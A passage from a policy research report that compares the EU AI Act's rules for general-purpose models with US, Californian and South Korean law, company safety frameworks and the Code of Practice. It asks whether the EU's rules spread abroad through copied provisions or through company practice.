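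| A regulator with fines and reach over foreign developers | A local representative who keeps the model's documentation; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The country's existing privacy law |

The last row is the easiest to misread. Before the AI Act, the GDPR already included turnover-based fines and required foreign companies to appoint a representative. A legislature that borrowed those clauses for its privacy law may reuse them for AI. That would be a late effect of the GDPR, not evidence that the legislature copied the AI Act.

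A provision in a foreign law can receive one of four verdicts:

- Copied: the drafters took it from the EU text with little change.
- Adapted: they took it from the EU text and changed something that matters, such as the threshold or the penalty.
- Parallel: the foreign law has a similar provision, but from another source.
- Absent: the provision is missing, or the legislature refused it.

Shared wording is usually the best evidence of whether a rule was copied or came from a shared source, because two drafters rarely arrive at the same odd phrase independently, though translation can hide a borrowed phrase or create a false match. A shared number is stronger evidence the more arbitrary it is, so a two-week deadline for notifying the regulator would be stronger evidence than a round power of ten. Shared structure is weak evidence when it consists of one sensible idea, such as stricter rules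 for more powerful models, and much stronger when several unusual choices appear together.

Drafters' own statements about what they used are the most direct evidence. But these statements tend to be about a law as a whole, and politicians may have reasons to advertise or deny a European model. A statement therefore supports calling a provision "copied" or "adapted" only if the provision's text also matches the EU's.

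In this report, a rule counts as "parallel" when the evidence fits an older source as well as it fits the EU. This standard puts the burden of proof on the claim of influence and will miss some borrowing that left no trace.

Claims that a jurisdiction lacks a provision also need evidence. In their survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" only after searching the primary sources and finding no relevant provision in any of the instruments they had mapped. If they could not complete the search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain. They also did not count a law as defining general-purpose AI if it only used a term like "foundation model" without defining it. Their method does not show why a provision is absent. A legislature's decision to reject the EU rule after debating it is stronger evidence against the Brussels effect than a failure to consider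 the rule at all.

### The American order of October 2023

The compute threshold has the clearest earlier source, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or intending to, to report to the federal government on their training runs and the security around them, on who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and on the results of red-team tests.

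Until the Secretary set more precise conditions, the US order's reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered data-centre clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 in about 11.6 days at full speed. Chapter V of the Act has no separate threshold for biological models or clusters, so either one in a later law would suggest the US order as the source. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" would suggest the same, since the Act counts only floating-point operations.

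The EU's separate class for general-purpose models predates the American order. According to the law firm White & Case, rules for these models first appeared in the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risk, the upper tier, as a new category in the political deal of 8 December 2023, 39 days after the order. EU negotiators therefore could have taken the idea of a compute threshold from Washington, but the dates do not prove that they did. They also chose a different number for the threshold and attached different consequences to it.

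*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares the American and European rules. Above the American compute threshold, a company had to notify the government and share information about its security and tests. Above the European threshold, it must also meet the safety duties in Article 55. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as an initial filter to find models that deserve scrutiny, and they think both sets of rules mostly use it that way.

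The texts also differ in what they count towards the compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the American order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A recital of the AI Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A foreign law with the same list would show European influence even if its threshold were American.

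President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign and state legislators had already had more than a year to read the order, and it could still be the source of rules written after it was revoked.

### Company frameworks and international codes

Before any law required it, some developers had written down how they would handle dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In such a document, a company typically lists capabilities that would be dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for them and which safeguards it will put in place if a model has them. The company chooses the thresholds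 for these if-then commitments itself.

One version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation research group METR, includes eleven companies that have published a framework. Eight are American, counting Google DeepMind with its American owner, and none is from the EU.

The Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries issued in October 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. Schwab and colleagues call the Hiroshima process the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by capability, whereas earlier international principles covered AI systems in general. A law covering only "the most advanced" systems may therefore have taken its scope from the G7, even if it resembles the upper tier of the EU's rules.

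The Seoul commitments are newer, and came too late to shape the duties in Article 55. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is dated 21 May 2024, long after EU negotiators had agreed the model rules. AGORA summarises the document as three safety outcomes that the participating companies are expected to achieve, and METR's list separates signatories that had published a safety framework from those that had not yet. The commitments could still influence the Code of Practice, whose drafting began later that year.

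### What the Code of Practice took over

The Commission had independent experts draft the code of practice. One vice-chair was Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 forecast on the Brussels effect. Article 56 of the Act requires codes of practice to take international approaches into account, and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general purpose AI* (2024) lists this among the six principles that guided the first draft.

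The second draft shows most clearly what the experts used. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) credited international approaches, "industry best practice" and developers' experience, along with EU codes such as the one on disinformation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) again credited international approaches and industry practice.

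The company frameworks had the clearest influence. Under the second draft, a developer would write a Safety and Security Framework that defined tiers for each systemic risk and the safeguards for each tier. The drafters suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a given capability would need specified mitigations. They also wanted developers to update their frameworks to take account of those other companies had published.

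In the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) keep these elements. They ask developers for risk tiers, safeguards for each tier and a forecast of when they will exceed the highest tier they have reached. They cite only articles and recitals of the AI Act as the legal basis for this commitment, so a reader who hasn't seen the drafts could easily take the safety framework for a European invention.

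Anthropic writes that the Code's frameworks "build upon Anthropic’s own Responsible Scaling Policy". This would be weak evidence alone, because a company has an interest in presenting a regulation as a general version of its own good practice, but the drafters' references to industry practice and the matching structure make it credible. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the Code's safety measures. Such a mapping can show that a measure had a precedent, but not that the drafters took the measure from that precedent.

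The Hiroshima code had a narrower role, as a source for the choice of risks more than for the duties. The second draft lists it with a United Nations report, an OECD paper and the interim international scientific report on AI safety as international documents that the drafters used to check whether a risk was widely recognised enough to include. The Seoul commitments probably had their main effect by encouraging companies to publish the frameworks that the drafters could then draw on.

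A law's list of risks can be hard to trace to a single source. Until official guidance was issued, the American order required companies to report any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of models to influence events, and self-replication. The second draft's systemic risks included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Only the last has no counterpart among the order's test topics. If a foreign law lists just the other four, the list could have come from Washington, Brussels or a company's website.

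The Code added requirements to what companies were already doing. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and must confirm it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push companies towards safer practices, which it could not do if they already met it in full. To detect copying, one should look for provisions like these deadlines in foreign rules. A foreign duty to publish a safety framework could as easily have come from the American developers whose practices had already influenced Brussels.

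### Three models and two thresholds

The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 is a factor of ten. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is that training takes six operations per parameter per token of training text (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The figures for the other two models below are estimates from Epoch AI, because the developers have not published the inputs.

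| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 line: AI Act | 10^26 line: US order of 2023, California, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

GPT-4 has twice the compute needed for the EU's upper tier but only a fifth of what the other laws require. If Epoch's estimate were too high by a factor of two, it would sit exactly on the European line, and the presumption applies only above it. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is five times over the higher line, so the same error would change nothing. (The American order never applied to it, because Trump had revoked the order before its release, and in some laws the number is only one part of the test.)

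The EU's threshold made sense for the models of its time. In a statement the day after the December 2023 deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) named only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25, and he thought the threshold was too high. By July 2025, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter worried that it was too low. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 developers would be in the upper tier, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider updating it.

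If a legislature elsewhere adopts 10^26, its drafters could have started from the EU text, but they would have had to multiply its threshold by ten and match the number in the American order by coincidence. A simpler explanation is that they took the number from the order, or from another law that had done so. They may also have wanted to cover only the most capable models of 2025 and chosen the next power of ten. The number itself does not come from Brussels in any of these cases, so 10^26 is weak evidence of EU influence, if not slight evidence against it.

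A threshold of 10^25 would be better evidence of copying, but not proof, since a legislature that wanted to cover models like GPT-4 could have chosen the same round number independently. Dates also matter, because if the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, the EU would match laws that had used that number first, and any influence would have run from those laws to the EU.

The number also cannot rule out EU influence on the rest of a provision. A legislature might take its threshold from the US and still copy the Act's term "systemic risk", its way of counting cumulative compute, or the regulator's power to designate models below the threshold. The upper tier of that legislature's law would then count as "adapted".

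## Whether AI companies apply the EU rules outside the EU

A company can apply an EU rule in other countries even if their legislatures haven't copied it. Whether developers of general-purpose models have done so depends on how they treat customers in places where local law is less strict. Outsiders know who signed the Code of Practice, what developers publish and which products reach Europe late, but they rarely know why a developer trained a model the way it did.

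### Who signed the Code of Practice

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Cohere from Canada and Mistral AI from France. Many of the others are small European firms. No Chinese developer is on the list.

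Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The company said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta did not sign any of the Code and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

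These signatures are good evidence that the companies intend to stay in the European market, but weak evidence that they apply the EU rules elsewhere. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties in Europe as the companies that did. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty within the EU, and neither benefit depends on how a company treats its customers in other places, such as Brazil. The safety chapter matters only to the few signatories with systemic-risk models, so 21 signatures do not mean that 21 companies follow its measures.

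xAI's choice is the most informative. If paperwork is the cheap part of compliance, one would expect a reluctant company to accept the forms and refuse the safety measures, and xAI did the reverse. Part of the explanation may be that a copyright policy limits what a company's crawler may collect, which affects the training data and so the model it sells everywhere. xAI had also promised to publish a safety framework at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the safety chapter asked for less that was new. (Meta had made the same promise and still refused, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

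### Can a developer split compliance by market?

Christoph argued in April 2026 that a developer can sell one model everywhere and vary only the documents that accompany it. Iradukunda had argued the opposite in an October 2025 blog post for the ILINA Program. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the post, the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so separate versions are too expensive and the Code becomes a global baseline for signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took a view compatible with Iradukunda's when the Code came out. It called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might indicate the norms that would shape expectations globally.

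But a rule about a model need not change the model. A developer can test a model thoroughly, write up the results for Brussels and release exactly what it would have released anyway. Going through the duties in Articles 53 and 55 with this in mind gives a mixed picture:

| Duty | What a developer could confine to Europe | What is hard to confine |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The file for the AI Office and European business customers | Almost nothing |
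| Summary of training content | The decision to publish one only for models sold in the EU | The information, which anyone can read once it is public |
| Copyright policy | Procedures for complaints from European rights holders | What the crawler collects, if one dataset serves every market |
| Evaluation | The report to the AI Office | What the developer learns about a model it sells everywhere |
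| Risk mitigation | Filters on European users' requests and answers | Changes made during training |
| Cybersecurity | Extra protection for European servers | Protection of the model's weights |
| Incident reporting | The report | Any repair to the model itself |

Cybersecurity best supports Iradukunda's argument. A model's weights are identical in Virginia and Frankfurt, so securing only the European copy would protect very little, because a thief could steal the American one. The Center for AI Policy counted cybersecurity among the duties that a company could save a little by limiting to Europe. That may be true of protecting customer data, but it is hard to see how it could be true of protecting weights.

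Documentation and incident reporting best support Christoph's argument. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic which of their incidents happened in Europe, and a company could use the same distinction to decide what to report.

Mitigation is harder to classify. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives dangerous help with growing a pathogen. The developer can train the model to refuse, which changes the product for everybody unless it maintains a second version. Or it can add a classifier (a smaller model that screens requests and answers) and switch it on only for European accounts. As Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022, compliance further down the technology stack can leave the general model unchanged. So "model level throughout" seems too strong for models that customers use through the developer's servers. It is more plausible for models with published weights, because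 anyone who downloads one can leave out the classifier, so a lasting safeguard must be in the weights.

A developer that could easily limit a safeguard to the EU might still apply it everywhere. Switching off a pathogen filter for American users would save a little computing but expose the company to a great deal of blame, so it would probably run the filter everywhere even without EU rules. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought it plausible that some widely available models from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already met many of the EU's proposed high-risk requirements. If a company would have done the same without a rule, its compliance is not evidence that the rule had any effect.

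Christoph's exception for frontier models holds only if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence development. Iradukunda's claim covers only signatories, and the safety chapter covers only their most capable models. The two positions therefore differ on a fairly narrow factual question, whether the Code has led any developer to change a frontier model before releasing it. Neither the exception nor the claim about costs is enough to settle this. Schwab and colleagues present both sides but name no developer that has said it made such a change.

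### Whether the paperwork itself can travel

Even if companies vary only their documents by region, EU-style documents might still spread. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team at a frontier developer preparing its first model report under the Code. The team can build a package for Europe alone, or one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret and accept. If the shared package costs less than separate packages for each country, developers will prefer it whether or not those countries adopt anything like the AI Act.

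For this to work, regulators in other countries must be able to use what the AI Office receives. Christoph wanted the office to require a standard summary with every model report. It would state which version the developer tested, how much access the evaluators had, how they brought out the model's capabilities, which statistical tests they applied and which hazards they covered. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the evaluation met their own standards without commissioning another. If the office accepts free-form reports instead, he expects every jurisdiction to design its own template and the team to have to prepare five packages.

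He admits that much of the groundwork is missing. Evaluation methods are changing faster than anyone can standardise them, qualified outside evaluators are scarce, and parts of the definition of a serious incident were still undecided in early 2026. He also limits the argument to countries that import more AI than they build, because a government with industrial ambitions may accept higher costs to develop its own evaluators.

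His two articles are compatible. In February he asked what could make the EU's paperwork worth reusing, and in April he warned that it would not necessarily be. Schwab and colleagues report his concern that companies build interim packages on their own reading of unclear rules, and that these become systems for a single jurisdiction that are expensive to unify later.

The February argument has a gap, though, because reuse saves money only if a second regulator wants a document. Schwab and colleagues found that ten of their twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force. The cheapest option there is to prepare no document, however well the AI Office designs its template. Customers might still ask for one, or the developer might volunteer it, but the developer would then be comparing the cost of one package with the cost of none.

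The survey found only one relevant instrument in Switzerland, and an expert reviewer attributed the lack of others to Swiss reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If that is right, the Swiss government is relying on companies to apply the EU's protections in Switzerland too. This may be reasonable for a small market in the middle of Europe, since a company would be unlikely to maintain a separate Swiss product. The Swiss case is therefore weak evidence of what companies do in a market as large as the United States.

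### One document for Brussels and California

California is a better test of reuse because its SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In December 2025, shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as its way of complying with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy.

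So at least one developer found it convenient to write one framework for several regulators. That fits Christoph's idea that reuse is cheaper than duplication, but it doesn't show that the EU set the terms. A Californian law prompted the framework, and much of the content came from what Anthropic had been doing since 2023, which had also been a source for the Code.

A company that uses one framework for both California and the EU also has to deal with different definitions. Gomez and colleagues, whose comparison Schwab and colleagues cite, found that SB 53's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. A developer can cover both lists of harms in one text, but it still has to decide separately whether an event is reportable under California's law, the EU's rules or both. The Code also entitles the AI Office to an unredacted copy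 of a signatory's framework, while the public sees only what the company chooses or is obliged to publish. Two companies that each publish a single framework could therefore be giving the AI Office very different amounts of extra detail, so Christoph's split could exist even where the public sees one document.

Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish safety frameworks, so publishing one there is not evidence of a Brussels effect. The best period for observing the effect ran from 2 August 2025, when the EU duties began to apply, to the end of that year. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and most leading developers already had frameworks, so those five months provide little evidence either way.

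A developer could provide good evidence by stating in a model report that it added a safeguard because of Article 55 and applied it to all users. Researchers could also compare a company's safeguards before and after the Code took effect, for users in Europe and in a country without similar rules. Research on the GDPR had similar evidence in the count of websites that gave American users European data rights. The debate about frontier models still rests mostly on what it would cost companies to apply the EU rules everywhere or only in the EU.

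According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda also argues that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, so developers may end up leading the Code's implementation themselves. If developers decide in practice what counts as an adequate evaluation and then apply that standard worldwide, its content will have come from the companies rather than the EU, even though everyone will be following the Code.

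### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Companies can also respond to EU rules by keeping a product out of Europe. The Center for AI Policy downplayed the risk that the Act would delay launches, but experience with other EU laws gives some reason to take it more seriously. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times that is optimistic about the Act's influence, concedes that some American firms responded to earlier digital rules by redesigning only their European services or making Europe-only versions.

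Three well-known AI products came late to Europe or stayed away:

- Google's chatbot Bard opened in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American and British launch. Google had postponed the European release while Ireland's data-protection regulator waited for information about privacy.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
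- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its specific complaint was about the GDPR and the use of Europeans' data for training. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then denied rights to the multimodal models to people and companies based in the EU, though not to the users of products built on them.

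The stated reasons in these cases were privacy and competition law. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so its duties were not yet in force. People who blame the Act for these cases are therefore citing the wrong law, though companies presumably consider all the laws together when deciding whether to launch.

The cases show that developers treat Europe separately when they think it worthwhile, and that doing so can take little effort. Meta did it for models with published weights by adding a clause to a licence. This casts doubt on the claim that a model's indivisibility guarantees a single global standard, because a company that doesn't want to comply globally or build two versions can withhold the product from Europeans.

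Withholding a product from Europe is different from making a separate European version. If the company releases the same version in Europe a few months later, it still sells one product, and the delay shows only that it didn't let European requirements set its timetable elsewhere. Stronger evidence that companies don't apply the EU rules outside the EU would be a frontier model whose European version had safeguards that the developer left out of the American version.

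### Counting companies that mention the Act

The largest study is by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which in 2026 analysed what 2,973 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation calls this a Brussels effect, but says it is "not yet broad-based" and is strongest where market incentives are strongest.

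The 47% is the share of companies citing the Act that are based outside the EU, and few companies cite it at all. Of the 2,973 companies in the dataset, only 13% (about 386) had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those (about 205) referred to the Act. Roughly 96 of the companies that did so are based outside the EU. If half the companies in the dataset are based outside the EU, about 6% of the non-EU companies cite the Act, and if all of them were, it would be about 3%. A single-digit percentage is therefore a better estimate than 47% of how many foreign companies follow the Act, though it still counts mentions rather than compliance.

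The United States is the largest source of foreign citations of the Act, but the number of companies is small. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, or about 34 companies, and 53% of those, about 18, are in information technology. One in five American technology firms in the data refers to the Act, a respectable share for a foreign law.

Hajdari writes that nearly half the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the figures don't support this, because the location of a company's headquarters doesn't determine whether the Act applies to it. As the article later explains, the Act covers organisations anywhere whose systems people use in the EU. An American software company with French customers may cite the Act simply because it has to comply. Hajdari also reports the Foundation's view that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned themselves with parts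 of the Code to keep their access to Europe. That motive would give them no reason to do the same for customers elsewhere.

Most companies in the sample have little to do with frontier models. They include banks, healthcare firms and telecoms companies, for which the important parts of the Act are the rules on high-risk uses. A bank's mention of the Act in its annual report is not evidence of whether anyone tests models for their ability to help make biological weapons.

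A mention of the Act also doesn't show that a company has changed its practice. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, perhaps because companies that already take governance seriously are more likely to read foreign laws. Only 12.4% of companies in the whole dataset had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. The Brussels Times welcomes the data as a sign that the Brussels effect is not dead, but says that companies mentioning the Act in their policies will not be the real test.

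A smaller study, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), covers the relevant companies but examines their privacy policies, which are less suitable for this question. It uses 74 versions of the policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The researchers recovered old versions from a web archive, matched the sentences of each version with those of the next and sorted 3,463 edits by subject.

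Mistral appears to have been the only one of the 11 developers to refer to the AI Act in its privacy policy. Mistral is French, so if the count is right, the result counts against the idea that companies apply the EU rules elsewhere. But privacy policies exist mainly because of privacy law, and the Act's chapter on models doesn't require developers to mention the Act in them. Tao and colleagues also noticed that some developers replaced the names of particular laws with broader phrases, so the Act could have influenced a policy that doesn't name it.

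The study also found that edits clustered in the passages on what data the company itself collects and in those for particular countries or audiences, and OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. In the dispute over splitting, this is what Christoph's argument would predict for documents. Even under the GDPR, the standard example of a law that companies applied everywhere, developers of language models write different terms for different places. However, the study's collection ended in August 2025, the month the Act's duties for model developers began.

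## South Korea's framework act

South Korea is the most likely place to find a copy of the EU's rules. Its National Assembly passed a general law on AI in December 2024, making Korea the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to have one, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The law's official title describes a framework act for developing AI and building trust in it, but most people call it the AI Basic Act.

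### How the Act passed

The Korean government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT assigned the drafting to one of its agencies, and a lawmaker introduced an early bill in July 2021. Park (2026) recalls in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry's leaders asked for expert advice immediately after the Commission published its proposal. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised them not to mirror the proposal.

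According to Park, the ministry still chose one set of rules for every sector, as the EU had, partly to extend its authority in competition with other agencies and partly because it needed the support of civic groups and progressive lawmakers, who wanted strict safeguards. He describes the result as modelled on the AI Act but less stringent. Park is a party to the dispute, since he chaired a subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the law. This is a reason for some caution about his view of the ministry's motives, but he also translates the main articles, so readers can check his claims about the text.

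A subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a merged bill in February 2023, but civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to its principle of "allow first, regulate later", and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 new bills, five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both. Lawmakers dropped the disputed principle and renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI", a term from a Canadian bill that later died. The chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee wanted the law to start before it was complete and thought later amendments could fix whatever was unfinished. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

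Ministers mostly argued for passing the bill quickly. Yoo Sang-im, the science minister in December 2024, urged the Assembly to do so for the country's sake. After the bill passed, the ministry called the law "pro-innovation" and promised the "minimum necessary regulation".

The ministry acknowledges the EU most clearly in its guidelines. It names the AI Act as one of three sources for the duties on high-impact AI, along with a Korean standards body's guideline and a risk framework from the American standards institute NIST. It also promises to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template, to keep the two compatible. This is good evidence of European influence, but it concerns uses of AI such as hiring, not the duties on large models.

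American technology companies also lobbied the government. In October 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked it not to require outside certification and to apply the high-impact duties to systems rather than models. Park says Seoul considered such views carefully because of its alliance and trade with the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung had described how companies already bound by EU rules might lobby for the same rules elsewhere, but in Korea these companies lobbied for lighter ones.

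### The duties on large models

Article 32 sets out the duties for large models. An operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the life of an AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by decree. It must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and submit the results of both to the science minister. The ministry specifies the methods in a public notice and has added a non-binding guideline. The ministry interprets the article as applying to companies that develop AI, not to those that only resell it or build services on it.

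The Act leaves the compute level to the Enforcement Decree, which the government issued the day before the law took effect. Article 24 of the decree has three conditions, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* confirms that a system must meet all of them:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

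The draft decree of September 2025 combined the compute threshold with criteria that the ministry would publish separately, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, described the drafts as covering systems above the threshold "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Designation as an alternative to the threshold would have made the Korean tier much more like the European one, but the extra conditions in the final decree only narrow the tier.

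Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model gives real help with growing a pathogen. The EU would presume that the model belongs in its upper tier, and the Commission could designate it even if it were below the European threshold. In Korea, Article 32 would not cover the model, whatever its capabilities, unless the government changed the decree. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is above both thresholds, but two years after its release, its developer could argue in Korea that the technology is no longer state of the art. The EU's presumption does not expire because a model is no longer state of the art.

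Some English-language accounts get the thresholds wrong. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* says that Korea uses technical thresholds while the EU regulates by application. That describes the EU's high-risk rules, but its rules for models also have a compute threshold, which is lower than Korea's. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed. The decree counts the total operations used in training.

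Park writes that Article 32 is in line with the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits and takes "partial inspiration" from SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He generally argues that Korea emulated Brussels, so his crediting California here carries some weight. The first request in the G7's older Hiroshima code, that developers identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle, is also almost identical to the first duty in Article 32.

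Schwab and colleagues find that, outside the EU, only Korea has written its own binding "upstream" risk-assessment duties, meaning duties that fall on those who build the AI. They also note that Korea names no catastrophic risk. Article 32 refers only to "risks", and the decree's third condition mentions harm to life, safety and rights without specifying how it might arise. A Korean developer could presumably cover all the dangers on the Commission's list for the EU rules, but the Act would not require it to.

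The same study cites Article 30 for Korea's evaluation duty. This seems to be the wrong article for large models, because the duties on them are in Article 32. Article 30 supports voluntary testing and certification, and asks operators of high-impact AI to try to obtain them. Article 32 requires a developer to assess risks but, unlike Article 55 of the AI Act, does not itself require model testing. That is why Korea can have a binding duty to assess risk even though Schwab and colleagues find no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU. A serious risk assessment of a frontier model would be hard to do without tests, and the ministry can prescribe methods by notice, but the statute leaves open whether a developer must test.

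### High-impact AI and labels

European influence is much easier to see in the rules on uses. The Act defines high-impact AI as AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of ten listed areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, criminal investigation, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add areas by decree, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The list resembles the EU's high-risk uses, though the Act has no counterpart to the EU's bans.

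An operator must judge for itself whether its product is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the operator must:

- manage its risks;
- explain its results and the main criteria behind them, and give an overview of the training data, as far as is technically feasible;
- protect users;
- arrange human oversight;
- keep documents showing what it did.

It must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, with no penalty if it doesn't.

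The ministry's guidelines then narrowed the category, mostly to fully automated systems. When the Act took effect, the government said no domestic service was high-impact yet, though self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which need no human ready to take over, could qualify. 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026) reports that the government had received only slightly more than ten requests for confirmation by September 2026. The ministry was revising the guidelines at that time and aimed to finish in January 2027.

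The ministry's interpretation also changed whom the rules protect. In Park's example, one company develops a hiring tool, a second resells it, a third uses it to recruit, and a person applies for a job. The AI Act requires the developer and the recruiting company to protect the applicant. On the ministry's reading of the Korean Act, the developer and the reseller have the duties, and the "user" they must protect is the recruiting company. Only the impact assessment is written for the applicant. A rule Korea borrowed from the EU can therefore do something quite different, and by the standard used for the five tested provisions, the high-impact rules would count as adapted.

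The labelling duties in Article 31 correspond to Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which is also outside the chapter on models. Under Article 31, operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must mark generated output. A logo or a line of text is enough for content that people view inside the service. Content for download needs a visible or machine-readable mark, and a realistic fake needs one that people can perceive. In the EU, the developer applies the machine-readable mark, and the company or person deploying the system discloses the deepfake. The Korean Act assigns both duties to operators and does not cover ordinary users, who Park says make most deepfakes.

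### Foreign companies, fines and the grace period

The Act applies to foreign AI that affects users or markets in Korea, as the law firm Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign operator without an office there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of four conditions: annual turnover of at least 1 trillion won (about €700 million), AI turnover of at least 10 billion won (about €7 million), an average of at least a million Korean users in the last quarter of the year, or an earlier fine under the Act. Korean data-protection law already used the trillion-won and million-user thresholds in requiring large foreign companies to name a representative. The EU has no size threshold for developers of general-purpose models.

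The maximum fine is 30 million won, which CEPA converts to about €21,000. The EU's maximum for model developers is never below €15 million, about 700 times as much. Microsoft's maximum under the EU rules would be about $8.5 billion, more than 400,000 times the Korean maximum.

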